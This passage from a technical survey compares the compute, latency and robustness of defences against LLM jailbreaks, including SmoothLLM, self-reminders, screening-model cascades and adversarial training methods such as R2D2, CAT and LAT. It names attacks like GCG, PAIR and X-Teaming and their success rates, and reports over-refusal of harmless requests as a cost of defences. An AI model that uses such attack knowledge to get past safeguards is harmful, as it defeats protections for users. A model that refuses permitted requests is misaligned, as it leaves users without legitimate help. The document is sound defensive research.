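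With two copies and 10% of characters swapped, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both. Robey and colleagues' main chart shows the best result from a range of settings for each model, which favours their method. In their comparison with fixed settings (ten copies, 5% of characters), SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate, averaged over four models, from 23.75% to 0.75%. A perplexity filter did at least as well with far less computation. Against PAIR, the success rate was 53% without a defence, 35.75% with the filter and 21.25% with SmoothLLM.

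Altered characters also make ordinary questions harder. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a common-sense test, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. On OpenBookQA it fell from 33.8% to 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve with four options. A variant avoids most of this loss by also answering the unaltered prompt, which takes one more generation. (According to the paper, the system returns that answer when the vote finds no jailbreak. But an attacker would then receive the harmful answer whenever the copies had defeated the attack, so the description is probably the wrong way round.)

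Later results are mixed. In *SoK*'s guardrail benchmark, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 13% to 2%, but the average success rate over nine attacks rose from 23.7% to 30.3%. The whole increase comes from one multi-turn attack, ActorAttack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. The average over the other eight fell slightly, from 23.8% to 23.0%.

### Counting tokens, passes and answers

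A language model can process a whole prompt in one forward pass, but it needs a separate pass for each token it generates. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, the answer has 300, a self-reminder adds 50, and a screening model uses 200 tokens of instructions and outputs a one-token verdict.

| Defence | Extra input tokens | Extra forward passes | Extra full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | 1,800 | 2,700 | 9 |
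| SmoothLLM, ten copies and the original | 2,000 | 3,000 | 10 |
| Self-reminder | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Screening model, prompt only | 400 | 1 | 0 |
| Screening model, prompt and answer | 700 | 1 | 0 |

The screening model's pass also usually takes less compute because the model is smaller. SmoothLLM's vote adds almost no compute if it judges the answers by checking them against a list of refusal phrases. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) tried Llama Guard, a screening model, as the judge instead. SmoothLLM then performed better but needed a second model and about ten more forward passes.

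Measured times depend heavily on how the copies run. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* that SmoothLLM increased latency and energy use by more than 400% on Llama-3.1-8B. In Robey and colleagues' tests, going from two copies to ten added only 12% to 18% to the running time on Vicuna and 31% to 33% on Llama 2. Batching probably explains these small increases, because a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory to generate each token and can use the same read for all ten copies. Robey and colleagues give no time for the undefended model, so their figures don't show the full overhead.

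### Self-reminders

A self-reminder is text in the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. Warning the model is not a new idea. In *Evaluating Adversarial Defense in the Era of Large Language Models*, Studnia, Zuo and colleagues (2023) tried prompts that alert the model to adversarial content, along with typo correction and fine-tuning, and reported robustness gains of up to 20%.

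In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman recently tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 250 prompts each, divided equally among direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, attempts to override the instructions, and obfuscation such as ciphers and odd spelling. Phi-4, one of the seven models, judged the first 500 characters of every answer. It rated 62.3% of the answers to obfuscated prompts as at least partly harmful, but only 7.1% as fully harmful.

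The test of defences was much smaller. It covered two models and 20 prompts, half of them obfuscated and half role-play.

| Attack success | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50% | 45% |
| Keyword filter | 35% | 25% |
| Self-reminder | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing by the target model | 60% | 5% |
| Rule-based "perplexity" filter | 50% | 45% |

The self-reminder did best on Mistral, where it reduced successful attacks from ten to two, and tied with paraphrasing on Llama, where it reduced them from nine to one. Chance would not easily explain reductions this large.

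The judge is a bigger problem than the sample size. For the defence tests, Niloy and Rahaman used a rule-based judge that counted any answer of at least 50 characters as a success unless it contained a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. The list had only straight apostrophes, so the judge counted many refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. In the main experiment, this error produced at least 80 of the 472 apparent successes, including 49 of the 102 for Llama-3.1-8B. It probably explains why they chose that model as one of the two vulnerable ones, since it ranked second most robust of the seven when Phi-4 was the judge. A reminder could also lower the score just by changing how a model words its refusals. Niloy and Rahaman call the defence results provisional, and they did not measure how often the reminder makes a model refuse harmless requests.

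The reminder also appeared to save time. Average latency fell from 4.2 to 3.4 seconds on one model and from 3.1 to 2.4 on the other, while paraphrasing took 7.0 seconds on Mistral. Niloy and Rahaman attribute the apparent saving to run order and warm-up. Another possible reason is that refusals are short, so a defence that causes more of them will look fast on a test containing only attacks.

Zhang and colleagues found much less benefit. With a self-reminder, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 3.0% of unsafe requests instead of 7.5%, but Mistral-7B stayed at about 28%, and three other models complied slightly more often than before. These requests did not include a jailbreak, so both studies may be right. The reminder needs almost no computation, but it reduced Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 81% to 48%. Mistral lost only one point.

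### Screening models and cascades

A screening model can check the prompt, the answer or both. Checking the prompt first may reduce average delay, because blocked prompts need no answer. Checking a complete answer means waiting for it to be generated. *SoK* compared the same screening models in both positions, and checking the answer always took longer.

The attack success rate also depends on which model checks the prompts. The average rate was 23.7% without a defence, 22.7% with Llama Guard, 14.3% with WildGuard and 13.5% with GuardReasoner. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before each verdict and caused one of the longest delays. All three were nearly useless against X-Teaming, an adaptive multi-turn attack that still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

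Running a capable screening model on everything takes a lot of computation, so some systems use a cascade, in which a cheap check passes only suspicious cases to a better one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic did this for its Claude models. The table compares their systems:

| System | Compute relative to the previous generation | Share of real traffic refused |
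|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for about 10% of traffic | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small classifier is a third of the size of the larger one. Running it on all traffic takes 0.33 units of compute, and running the larger one on a tenth of the traffic takes 0.1, so the small classifier accounts for 77% of the total. The fourth system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the protected model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier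 takes about 8 billion.

Anthropic had earlier reported an overhead of 23% for this kind of defence. If the previous generation in the table had the same overhead, the final system adds less than 1%. The final system may also be more robust, but the evidence is weak. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with about four expected at the earlier rate.

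The developer has to decide how many cases the first check passes to the second. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two thresholds, which settles clear cases and leaves those scoring between the thresholds to a language model. A wider band between the thresholds catches more of the first check's mistakes but takes more computation. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives an example with a decision threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 passes on scores from 0.10 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 passes on scores from 0 to 0.30, and the second check then takes up most of the running time.

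### Lifetime cost and the break-even point

The total extra compute for a defence over $Q$ queries is

$$C(Q)=C_{\text{train}}+Q\,c_{\text{query}}$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the compute for training and $c_{\text{query}}$ is the compute the defence adds to each query. Adversarial training has a large first term and normally no second one. SmoothLLM has only the second, and a screening model has both because someone has to train it. If defence A needs more training and defence B adds more per query, they cost the same after

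$$Q^*=\frac{C_{\text{train}}^A-C_{\text{train}}^B}{c_{\text{query}}^B-c_{\text{query}}^A}$$

queries.

In a made-up example, adversarial training takes 100 GPU-hours, or 360,000 GPU-seconds. A ten-copy defence adds nine answers of 2 GPU-seconds each, or 18 GPU-seconds per query. The defence's added compute equals that of adversarial training after 360,000 / 18 = 20,000 queries. The next table shows how changes to the ten-copy defence would change this number.

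| Ten-copy defence | Added GPU-seconds per query | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 | 20,000 queries |
| Caching saves 0.5 GPU-seconds per extra copy | 13.5 | about 26,700 |
| A 0.1-second screen sends 5% of prompts to the ten copies | 1.0 | 360,000 |
| Batching reduces each extra copy to 0.08 GPU-seconds | 0.72 | 500,000 |

Caching stores the model's calculations for text that stays the same, such as a long system prompt. It works only up to the first token that differs, so it saves little on SmoothLLM's altered prompts, but it works well for a fixed reminder at the start of every conversation. It also lets Anthropic's classifier check an answer as the model writes it without reprocessing the whole conversation each time.

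Screening shifts the break-even point greatly, but any attack that the first check misses never reaches the ten copies. Robustness should therefore be measured on the whole cascade.

The batching figure is close to what Robey and colleagues' timings for Vicuna imply, but it assumes that the GPU has spare capacity. A busy service already fills its batches with other users' requests, so nine extra copies displace nine requests, and the break-even point moves back towards 20,000.

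*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports training time and added time per query for defences on Llama-3.1-8B. Safety fine-tuning with MTSA took 5.5 hours. Among the defences that need no training, ten safety examples in the prompt added about 0.3 seconds per query, a perplexity filter 0.9 seconds, and goal prioritisation, which instructs the model to put safety first, 7.5 seconds. If training and answering used the same number of GPUs, these three defences would match the compute used for fine-tuning after 66,000, 22,000 and 2,640 queries, respectively. The timed prompts each contained 64 worked examples, so the numbers for ordinary, shorter prompts could be quite different.

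The formula also needs a time horizon, because a developer who releases a new model every few months has to repeat adversarial training each time but can apply SmoothLLM immediately.

### Why delay and compute need separate columns

A defence can add a lot of computation without adding any delay. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts the answer and the safety check at the same time and holds the answer back until the check has finished, so the user waits only for the slower of the two. But the system has to run all four components of the check on every query, even harmless ones. Three components rebuild the request and compare it with the original, and the fourth audits the prompt directly.

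*HE-Guardrail* (2026), which studies models that work on encrypted text, shows the same trade-off in hardware. Its screening models added no delay because they ran on a second GPU. When Llama Guard shared the main model's encrypted batches instead, capacity fell from sixteen requests at a time to eight. A table that listed only delay would not show that the operator needs about twice the hardware or can serve only half as many users.

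Checking a complete answer may take little computation and still make the user wait longer to start reading. A chat service normally shows the first words as soon as the model produces them, but with a check at the end, the user sees nothing until the whole answer is finished. *SoK* defines extra delay as the difference in total response time with and without the guardrail, which leaves out most of this wait.

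Averages and percentages can also be misleading. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average latency of 33 milliseconds for its defence, AdvGuard, but the slowest 1% of queries took at least 99 milliseconds. AdvGuard processed 21.9 queries per second, compared with 35 to 39 for two simpler defences. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), the relative delay from a detector falls from 17.6% on a small model to 9.4% on a large one. The paper attributes this to the detector's nearly constant overhead, but the added time roughly doubles, from 0.13 to 0.27 seconds.

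Timings taken during attacks can make a weak defence appear fast, because an attacker stops after succeeding, as *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) points out. That paper removes the bias by timing only the attacks that a defence stopped, but it still leaves out ordinary queries, which make up most of a real service's traffic. Speeds from different papers are rarely comparable because hardware and batch sizes differ. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives this warning about its own table of published speeds.

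Comparing running times at equal robustness also helps. *Attention Slipping* (2025) tuned SmoothLLM and another baseline until attacks succeeded about as often against them as against its own method, then compared time, memory and answer quality. At that setting, SmoothLLM took longer and lost too much answer quality to be practical.

### A replacement or a second layer

Robey and colleagues present SmoothLLM as a replacement for adversarial training. They argue that retraining a large model takes too much computation, and that outsiders cannot retrain a closed model at all. The second argument is sound, and a defence at query time may be the only option for someone with only API access. The computation argument is weaker for developers, who fine-tune their models anyway and can use inner attacks that need much less computation than GCG.

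The other view is that the two kinds of defence work best together. *SoK* counts an attack as successful only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own refusals, so each layer can catch what the other misses. This helps less when both layers fail on the same attacks. If Llama Guard and Llama-3-8B had failed independently, the benchmark's figures imply that about 19.5% of attacks would have beaten both. The measured rate was 22.7%, barely below the 23.7% for the model alone, so Llama Guard mostly blocked prompts that the model would have refused anyway.

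Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and that combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers. However, a probe reads the protected model's activations, which adversarial training changes, so a developer who uses both would probably have to retrain the probe. To find out whether adversarial training and a query-time defence protect a model better together than either does alone, researchers would need to attack the same model with neither defence, with each alone and with both.

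## Counting the cost of adversarial training for large models

A break-even calculation requires an estimate of how much compute adversarial training takes, and published figures for large models vary widely. R2D2 was the first adversarial training method to make a chat model much more robust to a range of attacks. Depending on the paper, it takes from 5 to 700 times as much compute as newer methods. This range comes partly from real differences between methods and models, and partly from differences in what each paper counted.

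### Attacking tokens, embeddings or hidden layers

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) trains on GCG suffixes, which consist of real tokens. A single GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes, so Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, keep a pool of 180 attacked prompts throughout training. At each training step, they draw eight prompts from the pool, improve each one with five GCG steps against the current model instead of the usual 500, and train on the results. They restart a fifth of the pool every 50 training steps to keep the attacks varied.

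*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) presents continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the embeddings of a harmful prompt instead of searching over tokens. It takes ten gradient steps to find a perturbation that makes a particular harmful reply more probable. GCG has to test hundreds of candidate suffixes at each step because the gradient only roughly predicts which token swap will work, whereas an attack on embeddings can follow the gradient directly.

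Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the vectors inside the network's hidden layers. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), the perturbation acts on one layer and only has to push the model away from the right answer. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues perturb four evenly spaced layers at once to steer the model towards a specific harmful reply. They perturb only the prompt positions.

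Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study a much simpler model than an LLM, a linear transformer that solves regression problems. They prove that training it on embedding perturbations protects it against text attacks, even though the perturbations correspond to no text. An upper bound on the model's error under attack falls as the perturbations used in training get larger. For real models, Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between loss under embedding attacks and loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all variants of Gemma.

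### Refusing harmful requests without refusing everything

R2D2 minimises the sum of three terms:

$$-\log p_\theta(s\mid\tilde x)\;-\;\log\big(1-p_\theta(h\mid\tilde x)\big)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the attacked harmful prompt, $s$ is a refusal, $h$ is the harmful reply, and $x$ and $y$ are an ordinary request and its answer. The three terms are those described earlier for refusal, the harmful reply and usefulness.

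The second term loses influence once the harmful reply is improbable. It is 2.3 when that reply has a probability of 90%, but only 0.01 at 1%. CAT instead uses $+\log p_\theta(h\mid\tilde x)$, which has no lower limit. Reducing the probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as reducing it from 100% to 1%. Models trained to lower this term too far stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues added thresholds beyond which the refusal terms have almost no effect. They also tried R2D2's version of the second term but found no setting that gave both robustness and reasonable usefulness.

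CAPO, the second method in the same paper, needs no ordinary training data. It compares the trained model with the original model $p_0$:

$$\min_\theta\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad m=\log\frac{p_\theta(s\mid\tilde x)}{p_\theta(h\mid\tilde x)}-\log\frac{p_0(s\mid x)}{p_0(h\mid x)}$$

In the second fraction, $x$ is the harmful prompt without an attack. With $\beta=0.25$, the target for $m$ is 2, so the odds of a refusal over the harmful reply should end up $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as high under attack as they were in the original model without an attack. Because the target is finite, going further and refusing everything does not lower the loss.

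LAT uses the same kinds of terms. For Llama 3, Sheshadri and colleagues preserved usefulness by penalising changes in the model's predictions on ordinary requests, which worked better than training on sample answers.

### Working through the pass count

Xhonneux and colleagues count every forward pass $F$ and backward pass $W$ in training. Suppose each training step uses $u$ ordinary examples and $a$ harmful ones, with $k$ inner steps and $B$ candidate suffixes per inner step. Over $S$ training steps, R2D2 needs

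$$F=\big(u+2a+a(B+1)k\big)S,\qquad W=(u+2a+ak)S$$

The $2a$ covers the two refusal terms, which each need one pass per harmful example. CAT and CAPO test no candidates, so $B$ is zero for both.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples per step ($u$) | 224 | 54 | 0 |
| Harmful examples per step ($a$) | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Inner steps ($k$) | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Candidates per inner step ($B$) | 512 | 0 | 0 |
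| Training steps ($S$) | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per training step, one A100 | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

R2D2 makes 82,368 forward and 448 backward passes per training step, and more than 99% of them serve the search for suffixes. In total it makes 708 times as many passes as CAT and about 300 times as many as CAPO. The paper's headline figure of 299 is the one for CAPO. (CAT's 54 ordinary examples should probably be 56, since its batches contain 64 examples, but this changes the total by only about 1%.)

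The settings for R2D2 make a much larger difference. Xhonneux and colleagues took the batch size from the project's code repository and assumed 2,000 steps, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500 steps with eight attacked prompts per step. With Mazeika and colleagues' settings and the same 224 ordinary examples, the formula gives 10.5 million passes, only 45 times as many as CAT and 19 times as many as CAPO. Their reported training time of 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, also suggests the shorter run. At 1,567.8 seconds per step, 500 steps would take 218 GPU-hours and 2,000 steps would take 871.

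The compute comparison also depends on the kind of pass. R2D2's passes are nearly all forward, while half of CAT's are backward. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward one, the ratio of R2D2's compute to CAT's falls from 708 to 474.

The two methods also start from different models. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 from the base model of Mistral 7B, so they had to teach it to follow instructions as well as to refuse. CAT started from models that could already follow instructions. R2D2's ordinary examples alone account for 896,000 passes in the original count, almost four times CAT's total. Starting both methods from the same model would remove this difference.

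### The robustness that each method bought

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each model with 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversation out of ten. The column for harmless requests is based on 40 prompts such as "Tell me a story", phrased as commands like those in the harmful dataset.

| | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
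|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, undefended | 75% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |
| Phi-3-Mini, undefended | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Gemma-2B, undefended | 70% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.76 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.64 |
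| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.58 |

The paper's table labels the second row CAPO, but the paper's text and list of settings indicate that the row is CAT. The text also gives R2D2's PAIR figure as 40% instead of 60%. With either figure, CAT protects Zephyr better than R2D2 against PAIR and about equally well against GCG, the attack R2D2 trained on.

R2D2's refusals look worse here than on another test in the same paper, where it refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions presented in its chat format. On that test, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 and undefended Zephyr refused none. Standard exam benchmarks leave out the chat format, so they miss these refusals for both methods.

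Some of the gain could come from further fine-tuning on refusals rather than from the inner attack. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this by training with CAPO's loss and no attack, which changed GCG's success rate by at most 2.5 points on Gemma and Phi-3. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes* used random perturbations of the same size as a control, and LAT at the best layer usually balanced accuracy and robustness better than the control did. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that refusal training without an attack reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 19.7% to 3.9%. Adding embedding and latent attacks reduced it further to 0.9%, with nine times as many passes. The inner attacks helped more against PAIR, where refusal training alone raised the success rate from 8.9% to 14.3% and the full method lowered it to 3.3%.

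CAPO may work with fewer than ten inner steps. With a single larger step, GCG succeeded on 7.5% of requests against Gemma, compared with 17.5% for the ten-step version, a difference of four requests. Exam scores were slightly lower with the single step. The formula above gives 138,240 passes for one-step CAPO, a quarter of the original total.

### From passes to FLOPs

He and colleagues compare R2D2, CAT and LAT on classifiers built from language models, and estimate FLOPs instead of counting passes. A forward pass uses each of the model's $N$ parameters for about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a text of $T$ tokens takes roughly $2NT$ FLOPs. Computing gradients back through the layers takes another $2NT$, and computing them for the weights takes $2NT$ more. An inner attack skips the weight gradients.

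These estimates are "dense-equivalent", meaning they use the full parameter count even if a method stores the model in compressed form or trains only a small part of it. The calculations below cover one training step of LAT on Llama-3.1-8B, with eight inner steps and the attack applied at layer 4.

| Part of the step | FLOPs, in multiples of $NT$ |
|---|---|
| Inner attack, eight forward passes | 16 |
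| Inner attack, eight backward passes through 27 of 32 layers | 13.5 |
| Forward passes on clean and attacked text, plus one to record the shape of the hidden layer | 6 |
| Backward passes for the weight update, on clean and attacked text | 8 |
| Total | 43.5 |

The inner attack accounts for 29.5 of the 43.5 units, or 68%. With 7.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens, one unit is 3.84 trillion FLOPs, so the total is 167 trillion.

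CAT has a higher figure than LAT in their results, at 184.5 trillion, because they ran CAT with ten inner steps and LAT with eight. By the same formula, CAT would need about 154 trillion with eight steps, less than LAT. The ranking of the two methods by compute therefore depends on the number of inner steps, which has little to do with whether the attack acts on embeddings or hidden layers. Other papers use different settings. For its LAT baseline, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 16 inner steps but made four weight updates per attack, or one update for every four inner steps.

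### Why training 0.0118% of the parameters saved only 29.6%

He et al. propose a version of LAT that needs less compute. It freezes the language model and trains only a small correction to the hidden vectors at one layer. It also runs the inner attack on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons removed from the MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of each layer's parameters. On average over three models, the method trains 0.0118% of the parameters and uses 29.6% fewer FLOPs per step.

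Training few parameters contributes little to that saving because each forward pass still runs the whole network, and the gradient still has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach the correction. Freezing the weights avoids only the computation of their gradients, which makes up 4 of LAT's 43.5 units, or about 9%. Reducing the number of trained parameters further, even to one, would save little more.

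On Llama, the new method saves 7.1 units, or 16%. Weight gradients account for 4 of these units, and ending the backward pass at layer 8, where the correction acts, accounts for 1.1. The remaining 2 units, more than a quarter of the saving, come from an implementation detail: the estimate for LAT includes an extra forward pass that records the hidden layer's shape, and the estimate for the new method does not.

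The Llama figure doesn't seem to include any saving from the reduced copy. The formulas give about 140 trillion FLOPs per step with a complete copy and about 120 trillion with a quarter of the MLP neurons removed, and the paper reports 139.8 trillion. If the reported number leaves out the reduction by mistake, the average saving is larger than 29.6%. The reported savings of 41% for Qwen and 31% for Pythia do match a reduced copy. But on Qwen, the new method also attacks layer 18 instead of layer 8, as standard LAT does, which shortens each inner backward pass. Attacking layer 18 would have reduced standard LAT's compute from 66.4 to about 59.4 trillion FLOPs, a quarter of the reported saving.

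The following results are for IMDB reviews. GCG optimised a ten-token suffix on 100 texts for ten rounds, a much smaller search than is usual against chat models. Compute is in trillions of FLOPs per step.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, GCG success | Compute | Qwen-2.5-3B, GCG success | Compute | Pythia-1.4B, GCG success | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97% | – | 99% | – | 97% | – |
| R2D2 | 58% | 3,750.4 | 35% | 331.2 | 19% | 161.7 |
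| LAT | 2% | 167.0 | 10% | 66.4 | 14% | 28.6 |
| CAT | 8% | 184.5 | 35% | 75.9 | 19% | 32.2 |
| New method | 15% | 139.8 | 26% | 39.2 | 33% | 19.6 |

The new method uses 29.6% less compute than LAT but is 13 to 19 points less robust to GCG. The gap is larger for random suffixes on Qwen, which succeed 38% of the time against the new method and 6% against LAT. Whether the saving in compute justifies the lost robustness depends on how robust LAT would be with the same reduction, for example with five inner steps instead of eight. He and colleagues don't report that test, which would be the natural baseline.

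### A budget for R2D2 and adapters for CAT

The R2D2 results in this table, which show high compute use and weak robustness, come from training runs limited by the available compute. He and colleagues chose the number of training rounds accordingly: five for Llama, seven for Qwen and four for Pythia. The number of GCG steps per attack rose with each round, so the shorter runs missed the strongest attacks. He and colleagues acknowledge that more rounds might have improved robustness. A curve of robustness against compute would be more informative than one point per model.

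The figure per step is also unusual for R2D2. The method first searches for a set of attacks and then trains on them, so He and colleagues spread the compute for the search over the training examples. For Llama, they halved the batch size to keep training stable, which spread the same search over half as many examples and roughly doubled the reported compute per step.

The difference in total compute is far smaller than the compute per step might suggest, because the total also depends on the number of examples. R2D2 trained Llama on 4,000 examples, in five rounds of 200 updates on four texts each, and used about 15 quintillion FLOPs. LAT would use the same amount after about 90,000 examples, or 4.5 epochs of the 20,000 training texts. On Pythia, LAT would match R2D2's compute after only 1.8 epochs.

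R2D2 may have had an advantage because, by the paper's description, it drew the texts it attacked during training from the same set of 100 that He and colleagues later used for evaluation. It still did worst against GCG on Llama, though it was by far the best method on PasswordMatch, a constructed task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens. With Pythia on that task, GCG succeeded on 4% of texts against R2D2, 52% against the new method and 88% against LAT. A ten-token suffix is a large change to such a short input, and latent perturbations may represent it poorly.

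For CAT, He and colleagues followed Xhonneux and colleagues in storing the model's weights at 4-bit precision and training only adapters, small matrices added to the frozen layers. For LAT, they trained every parameter. On Qwen, GCG succeeded on 35% of texts against CAT and 10% against LAT, but the gap could come from the adapters, the reduced precision or the choice of layer. They also report LAT's results at the best layer and perturbation size from a sweep, but describe no similar sweep for CAT. Comparing embedding and latent perturbations fairly would require training both methods the same way and tuning them equally.

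Neither restriction lowers CAT's FLOP count, because gradients still pass through the whole model and dense-equivalent counting ignores precision. They mainly save memory. Llama's 7.5 billion parameters take up 15 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and less than 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

### What each unit hides

The choice of unit can change a comparison more than the choice of method. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training, and that their own method needs nine times as many. R2D2 makes about 729 times as many passes as their method, but it used only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. A likely reason is that GCG can test hundreds of candidates in one large batch, which keeps the GPU busy, whereas the steps of a gradient attack must run one after another. Their pass count deliberately ignores this parallelism.

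In Xhonneux and colleagues' measurements, R2D2 makes 276 times as many passes per training step as CAT but takes 490 times as long, so passes can't be converted into time at a fixed rate.

| Unit | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Passes | The length of the text, the size of the model, the difference between forward and backward passes, and how many passes can run at once |
| FLOPs | Time spent moving data and starting operations, and how much of the GPU's capacity the code uses |
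| Wall-clock time | The number and type of GPUs, and the quality of the code |
| GPU-hours | The type of GPU, and how long the developer has to wait |
| Peak memory | How long the training takes |

The number of passes can be a poor guide to training time. CAPO makes 1,536 passes per training step and CAT makes 300, but Xhonneux and colleagues report 3.2 seconds for both. CAPO's texts were limited to 128 tokens and CAT's to 256, which would explain part of the discrepancy. CAPO might also have been batched better, or Xhonneux and colleagues might have used one timing for both methods.

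Estimated FLOPs can be similarly misleading about running time. On Pythia, He and colleagues' new method saved 31.5% of LAT's estimated FLOPs and 31.8% of its measured time. On Qwen, it saved 41% of the estimated FLOPs but only 12.7% of the measured time, a difference they attribute to fixed overheads such as starting operations on the GPU. By their formulas, CAT with eight inner steps should have been about 5% faster than LAT on both models, but it took 21% longer on Pythia and 33% longer on Qwen. The timings covered slightly different parts of each program, so some of this gap may not be real.

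Wall-clock time alone would greatly understate how much more compute R2D2 used than the other methods. All of Sheshadri and colleagues' training runs finished within 12 hours, but R2D2 ran on eight GPUs and the others each ran on one.

Training few parameters mainly saves memory. For every trained parameter, the AdamW optimiser needs a gradient and two running averages. For Qwen's 3.09 billion parameters, these take up at least 18.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each. He and colleagues measured peak memory use of 56.4 gigabytes for LAT and 14.8 for their method, a reduction of 74%. A developer with a 24-gigabyte GPU could run their method but not LAT, regardless of how many FLOPs each needs.

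All five units usually describe a single training run, but for fast methods, choosing settings and checking the result can take far more compute than training. At 3.2 seconds per step, CAT trains a 7-billion-parameter model in about 42 minutes. *MixAT* estimates that testing one such model with GCG on 240 prompts would take six days on an A100, so the paper's usual test set of 40 prompts would take about a day. Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 1,904 GPU-hours for all their experiments.

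### One codebase for twenty methods

Research on images has a better example of how to measure training cost. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented over twenty adversarial training methods in one codebase. They trained each of them three times on the same network, with the same data, batch size and number of epochs, and recorded training time and peak memory. Robustness here means accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of image attacks that needs no tuning. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories:

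| | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 6,954 s | 1.30 GB |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB |
| LIET (single-step) | 50.0% | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-PGI (single-step) | 49.9% | 2,647 s | 2.54 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS (single-step) | 48.6% | 1,824 s | 1.95 GB |
| ELLE (single-step) | 32.5% | 2,943 s | 2.50 GB |

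Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights from training as the final model, makes PGD about six points more robust and increases training time by 1%. All the single-step methods, including LIET, also used it. LIET looks almost six points more robust than plain PGD, but it is half a point less robust than PGD with weight averaging and takes 37% as long to train.

Measuring memory use can reveal large differences between methods with similar training times and robustness. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information saved earlier in training, much as Yang and colleagues' FAT does for text. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, FGSM-PGI took about as long as LIET and was almost as robust, but it needed 18.6 gigabytes of memory compared with LIET's 4.6.

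The procedure would need few changes for text, but the numbers would differ. Multi-step PGD takes about three times as long as a single-step method on images, whereas a token search can take hundreds of times as long as an embedding search. The image attacks change pixels in the same way in training and testing, while CAT and LAT have to protect against tokens they never trained on. The weights and optimiser also take up far more memory in a large language model than in the small networks of this benchmark.

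Pan and Yao used the same learning rate and label smoothing for every method, which may have left some methods better tuned than others. NuAT reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, where LIET reached 19.9%.

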